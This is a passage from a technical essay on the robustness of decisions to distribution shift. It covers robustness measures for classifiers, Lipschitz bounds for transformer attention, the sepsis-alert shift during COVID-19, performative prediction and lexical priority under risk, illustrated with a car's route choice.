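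Their simplest version replaces a share ε of the model's joint distribution with an arbitrary distribution. Let Δ be the joint probability of the predicted class and the observed features, minus the same probability for the runner-up. The most damaging replacement puts all its probability on the runner-up with those features. The two classes then tie when (1 − ε) × Δ = ε, so the robustness is

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ).

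For the blurred shape at the kerb, the joint probability was 0.0006 without a pedestrian and 0.0004 with one. The difference, Δ, is 0.0002, so replacing about 0.02% of the distribution would not change the prediction "no pedestrian".

This global measure falls as the number of features grows, because every exact combination of features becomes rare. The local measure avoids that problem by changing each of the model's tables separately. Detavernier and De Bock apply it to the naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the probability of a class by the probability of each feature given that class. Suppose two classes are equally common, and each observed feature has a probability of 0.8 under one class and 0.2 under the other. Increasing the number of features from 10 to 20 lowers the global robustness from 0.051 to 0.006, while the local robustness changes only from 0.35 to 0.36.

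Their first experiments used artificial data with three classes and four features. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 examples from distributions that differed to varying degrees from the test distribution. For each combination, they used 100 training sets and 1,000 test cases. They ranked the predictions by robustness and by several standard measures of uncertainty, and recorded the accuracy of the highest-ranked ones. The robustness rankings lost less of their value than the uncertainty rankings did as the training sets shrank and the shift grew.

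Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, repeated the comparison on 14 public datasets, with tasks such as predicting heart disease or whether a student will pass a course. They rejected the lowest-ranked predictions one by one and averaged the accuracy of the remaining ones over all rejection rates. For naive Bayes, the local robustness measure had the highest average on 6 of the 14 datasets, and on 9 when the classifiers had only 50 training examples and each feature value in those examples had a 20% chance of being wrong. On one dataset of student results, it then scored 0.898, compared with 0.864 for the best uncertainty measure. On census data about income, the scores were 0.850 and 0.870. Combining the two kinds of ranking sometimes gave a higher score than either alone. On data about solar flares, for example, an uncertainty measure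 scored 0.891, local robustness 0.900 and the combination 0.903.

The choice of distance had only a small effect on these rankings. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, compared total variation, the chi-squared divergence and the original replacement method on 11 datasets. For naive Bayes, these three measures and six uncertainty measures all averaged between 0.877 and 0.884. The differences were larger for generative forests, which average many decision trees into one joint distribution. For these forests, the three robustness measures averaged about 0.88, compared with 0.84 for measures based only on the model's confidence. Like the method for causal models, the method for these forests goes through a circuit once and takes the worst case at each changeable average.

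These versions need a joint distribution of classes and features, which many modern classifiers do not provide. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) gives a robustness measure, (p₁ − p₂)/p₁, that uses only the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the two most likely classes given the features. For the blurred shape, it is 0.33. The measure does not depend on how rare the shape is, because the underlying distance compares relative changes. To reach a tie, the joint probability of the shape and a pedestrian has to rise from 0.0004 to 0.0005, and that of the shape and no pedestrian has to fall from 0.0006 to 0.0005. The relative changes are 25% and 17%, although the total variation distance is only 0.0001.

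The measure applies to almost any classifier, and in experiments with several standard models, rejecting more of the least robust predictions generally raised accuracy. But with only two classes, it ranks predictions in exactly the same order as p₁, so it gives an operator a new interpretation of the model's confidence but no new information about which predictions to check.

### Text as a probability distribution

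A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers. Each attention layer then computes a score for every pair of tokens and uses softmax to convert each token's scores into weights. It multiplies all the vectors by a matrix V and replaces each token's vector with an average of the results, using that token's weights.

In its basic form, this calculation ignores the order of the tokens, so one can treat a text of n tokens as a distribution that gives each vector a probability of 1/n. Editing the text shifts this distribution, and the Wasserstein distance measures the shift. Castin and colleagues use a version that squares the distances before averaging them and then takes the square root.

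*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily long. The scores are products of vectors, so longer vectors make softmax steeper, just as a larger λ did for the car. In practice, most models rescale the vectors before each attention layer, which limits their length to some R. Castin and colleagues give two bounds for this case. In both, the matrix A determines the scores, and ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are spectral norms. The first bound holds for texts of any length:

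‖V‖ × (1 + 3‖A‖R²) × exp(2‖A‖R²).

For ‖V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 1, this bound is about 30. But Castin and colleagues' estimates for two trained models, BERT and GPT-2, imply that ‖A‖R² is at least around 100, and at 100 the bound exceeds 10⁸⁹. Their second bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens. For ‖V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 100, it is about 3,500 for a text of 100 tokens and 35,000 for one of 10,000.

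They also computed the largest factor by which an attention layer could amplify a tiny change in the vectors representing real text, using extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, this factor grew roughly with the fourth root of the text's length, so it doubled when the text was 16 times as long. The same increase in length quadrupled it for artificial inputs designed to be unstable. In the trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew even faster, apparently because longer texts also had longer vectors.

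These measurements mostly test the response to similar contexts, because each text represents one situation and its vectors change slightly. They cover single layers of models far smaller than current ones and do not measure whether the final decision changes.

Another approach is to design the layers so that a bound holds from the start. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, turn each attention layer into a small step downhill on a convex function. In one dimension, such a step takes x to x − η × g′(x), where g is the function and η is the step size. If the slope of g′ is always between 0 and 2/η, the slope of the step is between −1 and 1, so it never moves two points further apart. The resulting model has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the vector it is updating, and a finite constant in the distribution of the surrounding text,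 however long the text is. They prove that such models can approximate any function with the same limits on its sensitivity. But for the surrounding text they prove only that a constant exists, so an engineer would still have to calculate it for a particular model to find δ.

### Wording, order and the mix of examples

The distribution of tokens in a text usually differs from the context distribution in the criterion. If a prompt changes the stated probability of a pedestrian from "0.09" to "0.11", the size of the shift depends on how the model represents these digits, not on the difference of 0.02. The two distributions correspond more closely if the prompt is a list of examples.

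Suppose a language model has to choose a route after reading 100 trip records, 9 of which mention a pedestrian. An engineer could change the prompt in three ways, each testing something different.

Replacing two records of a clear road with records of a pedestrian raises the share of pedestrian records from 9% to 11%. This tests a decision computed from the distribution. The best route changes at 10%, so a change of route is not a fault here.

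Shuffling the records leaves their distribution unchanged, so the size of the shift is 0. If the order affects the model's choice, the decision is not a function of the distribution, and no δ works for a small ε. The engineer cannot test every order, because there are about 1.9 trillion even if all records of the same kind are identical. But if 200 random orders all lead to the same route, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of orders would lead to a different route.

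Rewriting "pedestrian" as "person on foot" tests how the model responds to similar contexts. The engineer must decide in advance that the two wordings mean the same thing, because no distance between vectors can establish this. A small distance between two texts also does not guarantee that the model treats every word alike. *Transformers through the lens of support-preserving maps between measures* (2025) constructs a function, not a trained model, that can become unstable when the prompt is long. In its example, two long prompts are almost the same, and the names "Alice" and "Elise" have nearly identical vectors. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, one name accounts for only 0.01% of the distribution, even if the decision depends on it.

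Models that generate text use masked attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so order matters. Castin and colleagues adapt their distance to this case by comparing only tokens at the same position, so swapping two different records now counts as a shift. The bound for texts of any length still holds. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) uses the same distance and bound. However, this distance is infinite between texts of different lengths, because each position has a probability of 1/100 in a text of 100 tokens and 1/101 in a text of 101. The bound therefore does not limit the effect of adding a single irrelevant word.

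## What a stable decision function can still get wrong

Upreti and colleagues conclude that a system that meets their criterion can handle minor variations in context, "maintaining trustworthiness across similar but slightly different situations". The criterion itself guarantees only that small enough shifts in the context distribution cause small changes in decisions. To get from there to trustworthiness, one needs at least six more premises:

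1. The decisions were good before the shift.
2. The shifts that occur in use are smaller than δ.
3. The right action in each context stays the same.
4. A small change in decisions does little harm.
5. The decisions do not themselves cause further shifts.
6. No situation calls for an abrupt change of decision.

None of these follows from continuity, and trustworthiness usually means more than all of them together. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, include performance, efficiency, interpretability, reliability and sustainability in trustworthiness, and treat robustness as one part of reliability.

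### A stable rule that was wrong from the start

A car that always takes Route B has a continuous decision function, because its choice never changes with p, but that choice is wrong whenever p is above 0.1. At p = 0.5, its expected loss is 5, compared with 1 for Route A.

Calibrated probabilities do not solve this problem by themselves. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event happens, so that when it reports 0.08, a pedestrian is present 8% of the time. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that a predictor can be calibrated even if it ignores its observations and always reports the long-run average. If that average is 0.08, a car using this predictor always takes Route B and has an expected loss of 0.8. A car that looks at the road and takes Route A only when there is a pedestrian also uses calibrated probabilities.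 Its decisions are less stable, but its expected loss is 0.08.

### Shifts larger than δ

The criterion gives no guarantee for shifts of δ or more, and such shifts occur. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that scores hospital patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared its alerts before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. On an average day in the third week before those cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert. On an average day in the third week after, 1,363 of 6,634 did (21%).

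If the model did not change, the mix of patients must have shifted by at least 0.11 in total variation distance, because a fixed rule's share of alerts can change by no more than that distance. A hospital that had chosen ε = 0.05 would have had a valid guarantee with δ = 0.05, but the guarantee would not have covered this shift, which was more than twice as large as δ. A Lipschitz constant gives a bound for shifts of every size, but for a large shift that bound allows a large change in the share of alerts.

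The shift was also gradual. Starting with the week of the first case, the weekly share of patients with alerts was 9.4%, 10.6%, 15.2%, 20.5% and 22.8%. The share rose 13.5 percentage points over the four weeks but never more than 5.4 points in one week, so an operator who compared each week only with the previous one might have found each change tolerable.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses said there were too many. But the alerts may have been right. Wong and colleagues did not measure their accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which left a sicker group of patients. A program that still flagged 9% of these patients might have been more stable but less useful.

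In other fields too, the size of a shift does not reliably predict its effects. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), which tests time-series forecasting models, cites several studies in which larger shifts did not consistently lead to larger losses. By contrast, *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a traffic experiment in which performance fell significantly at a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of only 0.02. The two distributions were 12% apart by the paper's measure of cumulative difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares only the probabilities of falling below each value, so it can be much smaller than total variation.

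The direction of a shift can also matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of clinical models, found that models transferred from academic hospitals to community hospitals but not the other way round. Total variation is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference.

### When the right action changes but the contexts do not

Suppose p stays at 0.2, but a street market opens along Route A and raises that route's loss from 1 to 3. Route B is now the better choice, with an expected loss of 2. But a car that decides only from the distribution of pedestrians on Route B must keep taking Route A, because that distribution has not shifted. This stable decision has an excess loss of 1.

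A concept shift is a change in the outcomes that go with given inputs, while a covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs themselves. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes concept shifts that leave the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so monitoring the inputs cannot reveal them. The sepsis alerts may have involved a similar problem. Wong and colleagues warn that many hospital procedures for responding to an alert assume bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate alert could have led to the wrong treatment for a COVID-19 patient.

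A designer can extend the list of contexts to include whatever changes the losses, such as whether the market is open. The change then counts as a shift, but only if the designer anticipated it. Measuring concept shift directly is difficult when some contexts occur only before or only after the change, because those contexts have no pair of outcome distributions to compare. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure is ill-defined in such cases. It proposes a replacement, derives an error bound that combines covariate and concept shift, and gives a method for estimating both from data. The method needs outcome data, which an operator may receive only long after the decisions.

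### Small changes with large losses

Suppose a car that can see the road always takes Route A when there is a pedestrian on Route B. Taking Route A has a loss of 1, and hitting the pedestrian has a loss of 1,000. After a software update, the car takes Route A in only 99% of these cases. The probability of taking Route A has changed by 0.01, but the expected loss on these trips has risen from 1 to 10.99. To keep the increase below 0.1, the designer would need an ε of about 0.0001.

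An average over all trips can hide a change in how a car responds to pedestrians. If pedestrians are on Route B on 1% of trips and the car stops avoiding them altogether, its overall probability of taking Route B rises by only 0.01.

With random choices and bounded losses, the designer can solve the problem by choosing a small enough ε, since the criterion covers every positive ε. A small ε may not be enough if the decision is a magnitude, such as a distance, and the loss jumps at some value. A car that passes a pedestrian with 5 centimetres to spare will hit them if it moves 10 centimetres closer, so an ε of 10 centimetres is too large. If the car passes with no room to spare, any movement towards the pedestrian causes a collision, so no positive ε is small enough.

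A large change in decisions can also be harmless, as when the car switches completely from one route to the other at the tie. The size of a change in decisions is therefore a poor measure of the harm it causes.

### Decisions that shift the distribution

The criterion treats the shift as external to the system, but in performative prediction the system's own decisions help cause it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can become wrong because drivers crowd onto the recommended route.

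The standard assumption in this field is a Lipschitz condition that runs from decisions to distributions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, state it for a model with parameters θ, whose deployment leads to a distribution D(θ). With s for the constant, it requires that

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ s × ‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the Wasserstein distance. A small s means that changing the model hardly changes the world. As the earlier bound for strongly convex losses showed, repeated retraining settles down if sβ/γ is below 1, where β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes between contexts and γ is the strength of the convexity. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that there is no guarantee of convergence if any of the assumptions fails.

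The car example illustrates this condition. The best speed was 10 − 8p metres per second. Suppose p is 0.05 when cars drive at 10 metres per second, and each reduction of 1 metre per second encourages more people to cross, raising p by 0.1. The car starts at 10 and updates its speed after each change in p. Its speed falls to 9.6, then 9.28, then 9.02, and approaches 8, where p is 0.25. It converges because each change in speed is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 times the previous one.

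If every reduction of 1 metre per second raises p by 0.15 instead, each change in speed is 1.2 times the previous one. The car then keeps slowing until it reaches 2 metres per second and there is always a pedestrian on the road. The formula for the speed is the same in both cases and has a Lipschitz constant of 8.

Even when the process settles, feedback makes the system more sensitive. In the first case, suppose something else raises p by 0.01 at every speed. The speed would fall by 0.08 without feedback, but with feedback it falls by 0.4, because the successive changes add up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the first. An engineer who ignored feedback would choose a δ five times too large.

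A stable model can still be a poor choice. A model is performatively stable if it is optimal for the distribution that it causes, and performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the distribution that the other model would cause. With squared error as the loss, the stable speed of 8 has an expected loss of 12. If any speed from 2 to 10 is allowed, driving at 10 has the lowest expected loss, 3.2, because it keeps people off the road. That speed counts as optimal only because the loss table leaves out people's interest in crossing.

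Hardt's main result concerns feedback that is too strong for the standard condition. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. Watch time is f + b × h, where f reflects the video's quality, h is the prediction and b is the strength of the feedback. For f = 1 and b = 3, repeated retraining from a prediction of 0 gives predictions of 1, 4, 13 and so on without limit. If training includes a penalty of λ times the squared prediction, the next prediction is (1 + 3h)/(1 + λ). For λ = 6, the predictions converge to 0.25.

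Hardt proves that the penalised predictions converge to a multiple of the quality signal, so they rank the videos correctly, but they can still be far from the actual watch times. For example, when the prediction is 0.25, the actual watch time is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, seven times the prediction.

Thresholds can prevent retraining from settling. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, which makes actual graduation rates jump at the cut-off. They also recall a simple example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Under squared error, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no single prediction is stable.

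Farina and Perdomo's remedy is to choose a model at random. In this example, predicting 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half makes half the outcomes 1 and half 0. The average loss is about 0.2505. The best fixed prediction for these outcomes would have a loss of 0.25, so switching to it would reduce the loss by only about 0.0005. Farina and Perdomo prove that this approach works in general, however the population responds. The method is to run a learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model, then pick at random among the models it has produced.

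Neural networks need a different approach because their losses are usually not convex in the parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes in the model's predictions rather than its parameters, which lets them prove convergence under a stricter condition on how the distribution responds to the model.

### The case for jumps

The car in the paper by Upreti and colleagues follows ranked principles, with human casualties ahead of physical damage. Read strictly, this means that no saving in damage can justify a casualty. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical priority. It is clear enough when outcomes are certain, but under risk one has to decide how probable a casualty must be before the priority applies. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers and objects to each:

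- Any probability above 0 is enough. The car's rule then jumps at p = 0. Since almost every action carries some risk, the demand is absurdly strict.
- Only certainty is enough. The rule then jumps at p = 1, and the priority almost never applies.
- The priority applies above some threshold in between. Two actions can then each be permissible although doing both is not. With a threshold of 0.01, a car may take a risk of 0.009 at each of two junctions, but the combined risk is about 0.018.

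Assigning an infinite loss to a casualty does not help distinguish small risks from large ones. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor who must choose between three medicines whose probabilities of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. All three have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses cannot identify the third as the best.

Finite losses avoid this problem but give up strict priority. They satisfy the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory, which is about preferences and is separate from the robustness criterion. For the car, the axiom implies that some risk of hitting a pedestrian is exactly as bad as scraping a barrier. That risk was 0.1 in the original example and 0.001 when the loss for hitting the pedestrian was 1,000. Smith notes that many people would reject this because they would never accept a risk of a severe outcome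 for a minor benefit.

Smith's own solution keeps separate scales for different kinds of value and ignores sufficiently small risks, an approach Lee-Stronach pioneered in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020). Smith adds that whether a risk is small enough to ignore should depend on how abnormal the outcome would be, rather than how improbable.

Legal limits and safety cut-offs are deliberate jumps with a more practical justification. People can learn a speed limit, plan around it and check whether a driver has obeyed it. A cut-off also prevents a series of small concessions, each of which looks harmless. Some protective actions work only if the system completes them, since a partial emergency stop may protect nobody.

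The main objection is that the data often cannot establish which side of the cut-off p is on. With 1,000 recorded trips and a true p near 0.1, the car's estimate has a standard error of about 0.0095. Estimates of 0.099 and 0.101 are then practically the same evidence, yet they lead to different routes. Citing that difference to explain the decision would be hard to defend.

How serious this is depends on where the jump occurs. At the tie, an error of 0.002 in p raises the expected loss by at most 0.02. At a cut-off of 0.01, the routes have expected losses of 0.1 and 1, so a tiny error in p can change the expected loss by 0.9. The objection is therefore strongest against cut-offs set away from a tie and applied to estimated probabilities. It is weaker against limits on quantities the car can measure precisely, such as its own speed.

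### Worst-case guarantees

If the probabilities are uncertain, a designer can also require an acceptable result under every plausible distribution. Wang and colleagues build this into their definition of robustness, which applies to a cost h. A system is robust if

|h(P) − h(P₀)| ≤ l × s for every P within a distance s of the true distribution P₀, and

h(P) ≤ t for every P in a set of plausible distributions.

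The first condition limits changes in expected loss, as a Lipschitz condition does, and the second caps the expected loss itself. The cap can exclude a bad rule that meets the continuity criterion. For example, suppose t is 1 and p may be as high as 0.12. Always taking Route B meets the first condition with l = 10 in total variation, but it fails the second because its expected loss can be 1.2. Always taking Route A meets both.

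Wang and colleagues add that even this definition does not ensure good performance, because a decision with a low, stable cost may still be far from the best available. They prefer a version that compares the decision's cost with the lowest cost achievable under the true distribution.

Robustness can be two-sided or one-sided. If p falls from 0.09 to 0.05, Route B's expected loss falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A two-sided condition counts this as a deviation of 0.4, but a one-sided condition ignores it because it counts only increases in expected loss. If the cap is high enough not to matter, finding the decision with the smallest one-sided constant is the same as minimising the worst-case expected loss over all distributions within the distance s, which is called distributionally robust optimisation. Since the true distribution is unknown, practitioners centre this set of distributions on their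 estimate.

Suppose the car estimates p as p̂ and allows for an error of up to 0.02. Route B's worst-case expected loss is 10 × (p̂ + 0.02), and Route A's is 1. The car should therefore take Route B if p̂ is below 0.08 and Route A if it is above. Allowing for error moves the jump from 0.1 to 0.08 but cannot remove it, because the car still chooses from a finite list and does not always take the same route. Randomising does not remove the jump here either, because the worst-case expected loss is still linear in the probability of taking Route A.

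As long as the estimate is within 0.02 of the truth, the car's expected loss never exceeds 1, but the car sometimes takes Route A unnecessarily. If p̂ is just above 0.08 and exactly right, this adds almost 0.2 to its expected loss.

A different worst-case rule does remove the jump. Instead of the worst-case loss, the car can minimise the worst-case excess loss, or regret. If it takes Route A with probability q, its largest possible regret is q × (1.2 − 10p̂) if p is as low as the error allows, and (1 − q) × (10p̂ − 0.8) if p is as high as the error allows. Making the two equal gives

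q = 0.5 + 25 × (p̂ − 0.1)

for estimates between 0.08 and 0.12. This is the ramp from earlier, with a Lipschitz constant of 25. Halving the possible error would double the constant.

| Estimate of p | Lowest expected loss | Lowest worst-case loss | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | B | B | B |
| 0.09 | B | A | A with probability 0.25 |
| 0.10 | tie | A | A with probability 0.5 |
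| 0.11 | A | A | A with probability 0.75 |
| 0.13 | A | A | A |

Simeone describes another approach, which replaces the distribution with a set that contains the true context with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system takes the best action for the worst context in the set. If p is at most 0.05, the set can leave out the pedestrian, and the car takes Route B. If p is higher, the set must include the pedestrian, and the car takes Route A. This rule jumps at 0.05 whether hitting the pedestrian has a loss of 10 or 1,000. Like value at risk, it ignores how bad the excluded outcomes are.

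### When continuity and worst-case robustness coincide

In one class of problems, continuity is equivalent to each of two forms of worst-case robustness. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) studies a sender who decides in advance what information to reveal to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The problem is continuous if small changes in the receiver's utilities cause only small changes in the sender's best achievable expected utility. It is robust if, for every ε, there is a δ such that a sender who knows the receiver's utilities only to within δ can still get a result within ε of what full knowledge would allow. In one form of robustness the sender maximises the worst-case result, and in the other the sender minimises the worst-case regret.

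Their example is a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. The candidate values a long-term contract at 1, a short-term contract at 0.1 and rejection at 0. The recruiter rejects unqualified candidates and is indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified one. If the recruiter breaks this tie in the candidate's favour, the candidate gets an expected utility of 0.5 by revealing everything. If the recruiter even slightly prefers the short-term contract, they never offer the long-term one, the candidate's expected utility is below 0.1, and all three tests fail.

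Gradwohl and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, the three tests always pass or fail together. They pass when the sender has an optimal policy that does not depend on fragile ties like the recruiter's, as is true in almost all such problems. The car's optimal value did not jump at a tie, but the sender's can, because the person who breaks the tie has different interests from the sender.

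The theorem does not show that the car's robustness criterion is equivalent to a worst-case guarantee. The theorem varies the receiver's preferences and keeps the probabilities of the states fixed, whereas the criterion varies the probabilities and keeps the preferences fixed. The theorem is also about the sender's expected utility, which can be stable even when the action changes.
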